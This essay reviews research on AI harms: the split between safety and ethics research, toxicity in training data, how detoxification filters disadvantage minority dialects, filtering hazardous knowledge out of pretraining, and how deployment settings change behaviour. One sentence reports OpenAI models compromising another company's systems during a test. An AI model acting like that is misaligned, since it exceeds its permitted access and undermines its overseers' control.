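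They also traced risks to their origins. A leak of private data, for example, starts with private data in the training text, while fraud starts with a user's intent. A risk is sometimes easier to fix downstream of its origin. Fixing one harm can also create another. Researchers found that methods for making models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups, which a team testing only for toxicity would have missed.

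The taxonomy is not yet a risk model. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on a specific application, assigned no probabilities, and illustrated the risks with invented dialogues. But they called for methods that few language-model researchers used, such as ethnography (the close observation of people in their own surroundings) and experiments on how people interact with chatbots. They thought such work was rare partly because few researchers outside the developers had access to powerful models.

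### What pushed researchers towards wider studies

These works gave researchers reasons to widen their studies, but there were also outside influences. The best documented is safety engineering, which studies how harm arises in aircraft, power plants and other engineered systems. In 2023 Weidinger and a different group of colleagues said that a system safety approach had inspired their framework. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point this out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) and cite 13 works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, 11 of them from 2018 or later. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) add in *Studying People to Study AI* that the AI safety community took in ideas from system safety after critics said it paid too much attention to technology and too little to society.

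Mass use is a plausible reason that researchers widened the unit of study, and the evidence for it is partial. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will almost never appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it would happen about 40 times a day among the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health daily, even if each had only one conversation. Research topics changed as chatbots spread. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that work on understanding models from the inside fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares are unstable because they come from only 34 papers, but the change is large. However, it does not show a move towards studying users, because researchers can attack a chatbot in a laboratory without studying the people who use it.

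Access to their own usage data was evidently not enough to make companies do wider studies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had plenty of users, yet Bo and colleagues observe that until very recently the three companies concentrated on what their models can do rather than on how people use them. Such data are still useful, and the estimates of harmful conversations about suicide discussed earlier depended on figures from OpenAI.

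Lawsuits and regulation came too late to have prompted the arguments of 2019 to 2021. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from 2025, and the Winters lawsuit and New York's RAISE Act are more recent. Such lawsuits and rules may help explain why developers would fund wider studies now, because a court deciding whether a chatbot contributed to an injury has to consider the user as well as the output. This motive is plausible but undocumented. Developers' own safety frameworks may even discourage wider studies. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination; NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

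### Safety and ethics

Judging whether the field has moved requires defining the field. Researchers who study harm from AI fall roughly into two communities. AI safety researchers have mostly worked on keeping powerful systems under control and preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. AI ethics researchers have mostly worked on discrimination, privacy and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise each community's criticisms of the other.

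Critics from AI ethics say that speculation about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. In the critics' view, these people have to wait for justice until a hypothetical future has been dealt with. Silva and Oduro, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose well-being is treated as humanity's. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics, a serious charge that doesn't establish whether the movement's warnings are true.

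The safety side's answer is mainly about scale. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". The argument is strong if the probability of extinction is more than tiny, but many critics doubt that it is. Loss of control is also less hypothetical than it was in 2023, now that OpenAI's models have compromised another company's systems during a test. Engineers have a separate complaint about AI ethics, that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not specify what to change in a model. Selbst and colleagues would probably reply that asking for a change to the model is the original mistake.

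Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, and judge each project on its merits. They object to defining AI safety by the methods of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work and many proposals for regulation. Their definition suits the study of whole paths to harm, which can begin with a biased dataset and end in a refused loan or a catastrophe. But it is their proposal for how people should use the term. Researchers who count papers have had to choose narrower definitions, and the choice affects what they find.

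### Counting collaborations

In a 2023 passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that generative AI was "forcing a collapse" of the barriers between the safety and ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller found that the two communities were still largely separate. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They placed papers and authors on the safety side, the ethics side, or in between by counting matches with each field's keyword list. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people on the same side.

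That figure needs some unpacking, because 51% of these authors were "mixed", with keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted them. Their other results give a clue. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed within the group. For every tie across the divide, that implies 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then:

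(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure and leaves no room for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice makes the divide look cleaner than it is.

Some of the separation is real, since random pairing would put only about half of the ties within one side. But researchers tend to write with colleagues in their own speciality, and a similar count for machine translation and computer vision, for example, might also show few shared papers. Other results in the study are less stark. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, which is below the 21.5% expected by chance but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the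 communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with safety and ethics.

Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of whether researchers widened what they study, because a team of only ethics researchers could trace a harm from training data to an injured user, and a team from several fields could spend years on a single benchmark.

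### Counting methods and harms

Silva and Oduro come closer to testing the claim because they examined papers' topics and methods. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that safety papers differ sharply from ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282, or 6.4%, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025.

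| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The contrast in the last row comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model that ethics means research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and that safety means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Most ethics papers would therefore be expected to mention harm to people. The definitions also make the trend harder to interpret. The share of safety papers that mention such harm was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, which suggests little change, but if a safety researcher began to study injured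 users, the model might well have classified the new papers as ethics. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout.

That steady share is also mild evidence against the claim that safety research crowds out ethics research, at least in the number of papers. It doesn't measure funding or political attention. However, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences, where nearly all safety research appears.

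Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety to match the one in developers' frameworks. When they compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appear in both studies, they found that 81.1% of the ethics papers kept that label, but only 27.3% of the safety papers did. Most of the other safety papers went into categories for reliability or general machine learning. "Safety" therefore refers to largely different research in the two studies, and the 83.1% and the 11% should not be read as describing the same people. The thirteenfold growth in safety's share also depends on the definition, since the starting share would be higher if older work on reliability were included.

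The definitions are less able to explain the rows on methods, because neither requires a particular method. Researchers can study misuse or loss of control by observing people or deployed systems, but only about 1% of safety papers did. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so a focus on catastrophes does not explain the low share. The argument for widening the unit of study came largely from the ethics community, yet more than two thirds of its papers use automated metrics and fewer than one in ten use data from participants. By this measure, practice in both communities has moved only a short way towards the changes that researchers argued for in 2019.

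The count may make practice look narrower than it is. Silva and Oduro left out journals, preprints, company reports and conferences on human–computer interaction, where much research with participants appears. Abstracts can also omit harms that the full papers discuss.

Their main concern is racism. No safety abstract named Black communities. That result was more likely because they classed most work on social bias as ethics, so they separately checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies that found detoxification, hate-speech filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2021 about such side effects of tools meant to make models safer. With safety and ethics research divided, the people who build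 these tools may never see the findings if they read only safety research.

### Why few studies involve people

To find out why studies with human participants are rare, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline, respondents valued such research more than they practised it. When asked how useful different methods would be for four possible harms, technical researchers favoured human studies less strongly than sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with its social setting. Support for human studies was also weaker when the harm was less severe or further in the future.

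The biggest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8 and career worries at 0.9. One interviewee said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another had lost the grant for a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI. Some junior researchers had advisers who discouraged work with human subjects, and one planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research.

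Some of the reluctance is better justified. Interviewees from several disciplines criticised existing experiments for poor controls, or for not measuring what researchers claimed they measured. Bo and colleagues worry that requiring human participants would lead to what they call "human-washing", where researchers add a few participants for show. Several interviewees wanted more qualitative work, because careful conversations with as few as ten people can reveal how a harm happens.

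The apparent agreement that human research is valuable should carry less weight than the list of obstacles. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the safety and ethics communities together, and they think the people who volunteered for interviews were probably already sympathetic to such research. People who consider it a waste of time had little reason to take part. Researchers from industry were also under-represented relative to their influence.

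Companies update models too often for anyone to test every version with people, a problem that an industry researcher raised and that more money would not solve. The British trial with medical scenarios, for example, tested models that are now out of date, whereas an automated benchmark can be rerun the day a new model comes out.

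## Tracing harms to training data

An automated benchmark can show that a new model still writes abusive text, but not why. Part of the explanation may lie in the model's training data, so researchers try to trace bad outputs back to it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on who should answer for harm from language models. It sorts harms by the stage at which they begin and points out that a harm nobody deals with at one stage can resurface at the next.

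### What outsiders can see

Developers collect, filter and label text, then train a model on it, before the model produces any output. The output is the easiest step to observe, since anyone with access to the model can ask for as many answers as they like. Training is hard to interpret even for the people who run it. It condenses the text into billions of numbers, and nobody can recover the original documents from them, apart from passages the model has memorised.

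Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web pages, so people rate a sample of texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and developers train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to imitate the ratings. Some collections of rated comments are public, but others belong to companies, and outsiders cannot check them.

Developers disclose little about filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, lists duplicates, personal data and sexual material among what its developer filtered out, but gives no quantities for the filtering.

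Collection is often just as hidden, but the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is an exception. Its makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published copies of C4 with and without its filters and examined the filters' effects. The filters, including rules against very short pages, unfinished sentences and banned words, reduced the snapshot's English text from about 1.4 trillion words to 156 billion.

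About half of the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Many Indian and Nigerian sites may use foreign servers, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### The data argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse, even if it covers much of the web, because some people write far more of the web than others. Dominant views are therefore over-represented, and a model trained on them also learns biases that can harm marginalised groups. Adding more text from the same sources will not correct this. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a language model, which in the paper's view strings words together by probability without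 reference to meaning.

Bender and colleagues also warn of "documentation debt". A team that gathers text faster than it can describe it will end up with a dataset too large to document afterwards, and if the model then produces harmful output, nobody will know where to look for the source. They recommend spending money on choosing and documenting data instead of taking in everything on the web. They give good reasons to expect harm from undocumented data, but measuring the link between data and output takes an experiment.

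### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues had run such an experiment a few months earlier in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four toxicity levels, and cut each sentence in half. They then gave each first half to a language model and collected 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

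Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored the results. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.7 means a text has roughly a 70% chance of being toxic; it doesn't measure how offensive the text is. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time. They also warned that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man".

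GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because each prompt had 25 chances to go wrong. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance per continuation would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.50

The average chance would be higher if the risk were concentrated in certain prompts.

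Gehman and colleagues then examined the roughly eight million documents used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Perspective API rated 4.3% of them, or about 340,000, as toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of the dataset. OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive Reddit forums. The data still included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

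Finding toxic text in both a model's training data and its output does not prove that the data caused the output. The researchers got better evidence by giving GPT-2 additional training on either non-toxic or toxic documents. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after training on toxic ones. The training data clearly affected how often the model produced toxic text, although 23% is still high.

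Another of their results shows that a prompt can override a style instruction, but it is little evidence of what a model would do if it had never seen toxic text. They report that a model trained only on Wikipedia was almost as toxic as the others when prompted, which seems to show that clean data is not enough. But their description of the set-up indicates that the model was CTRL, which was also trained on web text and was given a code instructing it to write in the style of Wikipedia.

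All of these models are old, and none had the post-training that makes a modern chatbot decline to write abuse. The percentages are out of date, but researchers still use the method of changing the data and measuring the output again.

### When a repair moves the harm

If toxic text in the data leads to toxic output, removing that text is an obvious fix. C4's makers had tried a simple version, deleting every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, so using it on the whole web is an example of the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

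Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters, but 21% of the words. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. Many of the removed pages that mentioned gay people or lesbians were sexual or offensive, but others discussed topics such as same-sex marriage.

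The list also deleted 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These dialect labels come from a program trained on tweets, so they may be wrong for ordinary web pages. Most of the scarcity of African American English in C4 must have arisen earlier, in the collection of pages or in other filters. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished dataset, and reversing a 42% loss would raise its share only to about 0.11%.

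In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to an already trained GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text, raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities.

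Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalents in White-aligned English. The gap grew as detoxification became stronger, and at the most extreme setting of one method, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on the African American English tweets. Developers would not release a model in that state, but the steady growth of the gap suggests that detoxification itself was widening it.

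Xu and colleagues trace the problem to labelling. The people who rate comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Toxic comments also often target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. Every method that relies on those ratings then steers the language model away from the dialect and those words. They give the example of Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay. Microsoft's restrictions may have prevented another Tay, but they also kept Zo from having ordinary conversations about Islam, though it could discuss Christianity.

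To reduce toxic output, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models from scratch on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents with high Perspective toxicity scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. It reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 17%, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

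Performance declined more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting text about the women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English. Training on less text may explain some of the general decline, but it does not by itself explain these differences.

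Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic, including when the prompt was in African American English. They also found that the classifier became less reliable after strong detoxification, when most of the outputs it scored as very likely to be toxic were harmless. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", so optimising the score further would have discouraged the model from mentioning gay people.

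None of these studies followed a user who came to harm. Poor prediction of a dialect is a hazard that could cause harm if, for instance, a chatbot misread a patient's description of symptoms.

### Filtering since 2025

Most developers still use simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Recent research is more ambitious, and much of it aims to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, which can't be recalled afterward.

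O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology that could be used for harm as well as good, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on what remained. Their strongest filter took out about 8% of pretraining documents. The models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later attempts to train the knowledge back in much better than models with safeguards added in post-training. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore recover some of what a filter removed.

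Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This suppressed medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, reaching a given level in medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power as it did without the filter.

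The Chinese developer Moonshot has since tried something similar on a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3.

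The cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth of the improvement. One explanation is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so the filter could not undo anything K3 had already learned. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot also removed cyber material from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the scores do not isolate the effect of filtering text either.

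The filter achieved one narrow aim. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would push the limit of cyber capability further, and the released model's 81% is below the 85.7% that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored. The unfiltered version would have exceeded that score. However, the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

The bromide case would be even harder to prevent this way, because the fact behind it was ordinary chemistry. A filter that removed medical text might also have deleted the warnings.

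The case for filtering training data for quality, as opposed to safety, may be getting weaker. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. If that holds generally, developers will have less reason to accept the side effects of crude filters to make a model more capable. Dangerous text could still cause harm, since a model that can extract useful information from low-quality text can presumably extract dangerous information too.

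The side effects of filtering are still a concern. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters, including C4's word list. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. Because of this restriction, the percentages do not give the share of all sentences with such mentions that the list would remove, and they could exaggerate or hide a difference between the groups.

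Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That number is probably higher because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Even so, a word list from a search engine seems unlikely to be the best way to decide what a model should learn.

### Which text is responsible?

Finding the text behind a model's behaviour is difficult even for an outsider who has both the model and its training data. Dodge and colleagues tried it with a question-answering model trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that each forced a choice between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared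 with 65.7% for "Arab".

The pattern fits, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. The model had also been trained further on other data, which could have contributed to the bias.

A causal claim requires a comparison. Let B(D) be how often a model trained on dataset D shows some behaviour. The contribution of one document d is then:

B(D) − B(D without d)

Measuring a document's effect on a model directly means training the model again without that document. Welbl and colleagues needed about five days on 128 processor cores to train one fairly small model. Repeating that for each of C4's 365 million documents would take about five million years on the same machines. Researchers in data attribution look for ways to estimate the effect without retraining.

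Even a perfect measurement could mislead, because training documents repeat the same facts. Many chemistry pages presumably explain that bromide resembles chloride. Deleting any one of them would leave the chatbot's answer unchanged, so each page's measured contribution would be zero, although the model must have learned the fact from some of them.

Welbl and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a whole category of text. Such experiments can show that a kind of text matters, but not which page or author was responsible. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot usually cannot run them, because they have neither the training data nor the computing power to retrain the model.

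## Adding the deployment setting: product, users and institutions

Outsiders who cannot retrain a commercial chatbot can still study what happens when people use it. This means studying the product around the model, the person who reads the answer, and the institutions that act on it, rather than what led to the output.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues sort safety tests by how much of the deployment setting they cover. A capability evaluation tests an AI system or one of its components alone, for example by counting false statements in its answers. A human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, including whether it works for them and how it affects them. A systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy or the natural environment, some of which appear only when the system is widely used. Researchers can work on all three layers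 at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to show that one harm needs different measurements at each layer. At the capability layer, a developer can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or run TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. But factual accuracy alone does not determine whether an output misinforms people. A fake video of a cat scuba diving is unlikely to fool people, while a real photograph presented as evidence for a false claim may well mislead them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how credible an output looks and whether it concerns a sensitive topic, such as an election.

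At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people believe the output and whether it changes their views or behaviour. Such studies can reveal side effects that no test of the model would show. For instance, labelling some content as fake can make readers more likely to believe unlabelled content, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. A developer who checked only the labels' accuracy would miss this effect.

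At the systemic layer, researchers might track public trust in the news, or estimate how much of what people read is false. They can also compare places with different levels of access to an AI system, as one study did using activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These measurements require widespread use of the system, so they come too late to prevent the first harms. AI's effect on trust in the news is also difficult to separate from other influences.

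An event in May 2023 involved all three layers. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator can produce a convincing explosion, but not that news outlets would believe the image or that investors would react.

The misinformation example lists useful measurements but gives no rule for combining them. Suppose that a model's statements are 90% accurate, that its false statements change the minds of one reader in 20, and that trust in the news has fallen by three points. We could not calculate a probability of harm from these figures, because we would not know how many people saw the false statements or what they did next. The framework organises the evidence that a system-level risk model needs, but it does not provide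 the model.

### How few evaluations go beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, keeping only those already run on a generative AI system. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters tested text output, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video.

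Having many tests did not guarantee broad coverage either. The survey found 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping or misrepresenting a group, but 17% covered the same narrow subject, the association of men and women with particular occupations.

The survey probably understates how much user testing takes place. Companies routinely test their products on people but seldom publish the results, and until recently they tested mainly to improve the product, not to look for harm. The survey also relied on the knowledge of a group centred on one AI laboratory, which may have favoured benchmarks over other methods such as field studies in hospitals.

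*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent, though it does not use the three layers. It audits 16 benchmarks that people use to judge whether a model behaves as intended. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

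None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model helps its user check an answer, for example by stating its uncertainty or citing a source. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, got partial credit for testing whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer, and the other 15 got none. Four benchmarks, including τ-bench, dealt substantially with interaction, but each covered a different part of it.

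Benchmarks that use data from real users still had gaps. Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between models, received a non-zero score on four of the eight features. Arena-Hard uses prompts from Chatbot Arena but received a non-zero score on only one. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations, but it scores single responses, so it cannot measure how a conversation develops.

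Vishwarupe and colleagues' count of four interactional benchmarks out of 16 is not comparable with the earlier figure of 9.1%. They picked influential benchmarks and deliberately included some about interaction, so their sample cannot show how common such tests are. Their eight features come from research on human–computer interaction, and they accept that a different set would produce a different audit. Silva and Oduro found that only about 1% of safety papers use data from participants, which is better evidence of how common such work is and gives little sign that the gap has closed.

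### The same model in different settings

Vishwarupe and colleagues express their argument as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding around the model, such as its system prompt, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

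Suppose two hospitals install the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system may catch a dangerous combination that the first misses, even though every test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

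Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how much the scaffolding matters in practice by running three models with four kinds of system prompt. One added no special instructions, one told the model to clarify the request first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to help the user check the answer. Each model received 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each system prompt, which gave 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 questions left out information that a good answer would need. Two raters scored the transcripts without knowing which system prompt had produced them.

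The table shows the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer to an incomplete question.

| Model | No special instructions | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help users check answers raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 transcripts and made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's. Llama's own score was highest with no special instructions. But each average comes from only 12 transcripts, and the differences between Llama's scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is clear enough to matter to a company that tunes its system prompt on one model and later switches to another.

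The contrast may partly reflect the models' ages, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Opus 4.7 is much newer. Current models might respond more alike. The study also had no human participants, so raters could judge whether the text offered help with checking, but the study could not show whether users would have checked anything. It tested the model together with part of the product but did not test the human interaction layer.

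Bean and colleagues did reach that layer in their randomised trial of medical advice, and their results give a rough idea of where the accuracy goes. The share of answers with a relevant condition fell from 94.9% for the models alone to between 66% and 73% in conversation, and to under 34.5% in people's final answers. So:

- from the model alone to the conversation, 70% to 77% of the accuracy survives (66 ÷ 94.9 and 73 ÷ 94.9);
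- from the conversation to the person's final answer, at most about half survives (34.5 ÷ 73 and 34.5 ÷ 66).

This calculation is approximate because it uses averages, and because some participants may have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned. But it suggests that helping people retain what the models tell them would do more good than improving the models' questions. If developers taught the models to ask good enough questions to perform as well in conversation as they do alone, but people still lost half of the answers, about 47% of people would end up with a relevant condition. If people instead kept everything the models already told them, 66% to 73% would. Getting people to notice and use a correct suggestion is at least partly a matter of product design.

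Before the trial, language models' near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams could easily have reassured a hospital or regulator. Nature Asia (2026) summarises the researchers' conclusion that current models are not ready for use in direct patient care. The trial supports that conclusion for the three older models it tested and for members of the public with no special training. A doctor using the same model would be a different C, which the trial did not test.

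### Is safety a property of the model?

If the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, perhaps nobody should call a model itself safe or unsafe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came close to this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email can be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model doesn't have access to it, so to avoid writing phishing emails it would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

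Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy far more than false ones did. They conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also recommend looking for patterns of misuse across hundreds of requests from an account, because a single request reveals much less.

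Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed that some protections belong in the product or its setting, but argued that changing the model itself sometimes makes sense. He thinks deciding where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option do not help.

Their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions and think safety training has some use. They write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. The remaining disagreement is about which harms belong in which group, which depends largely on whether the model has enough information to recognise the harm.

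O'Keefe's position is strongest for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any setting. Text that reveals someone's private data is similar, since the harm begins when another person reads it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position holds best when the same output can be harmless or harmful, as with phishing emails and homework answers. They originally counted sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception, but corrected this because a model cannot verify consent. Many developers block all sexual images anyway, which burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. The right place to intervene therefore also depends on how much refusing harmless requests would burden users.

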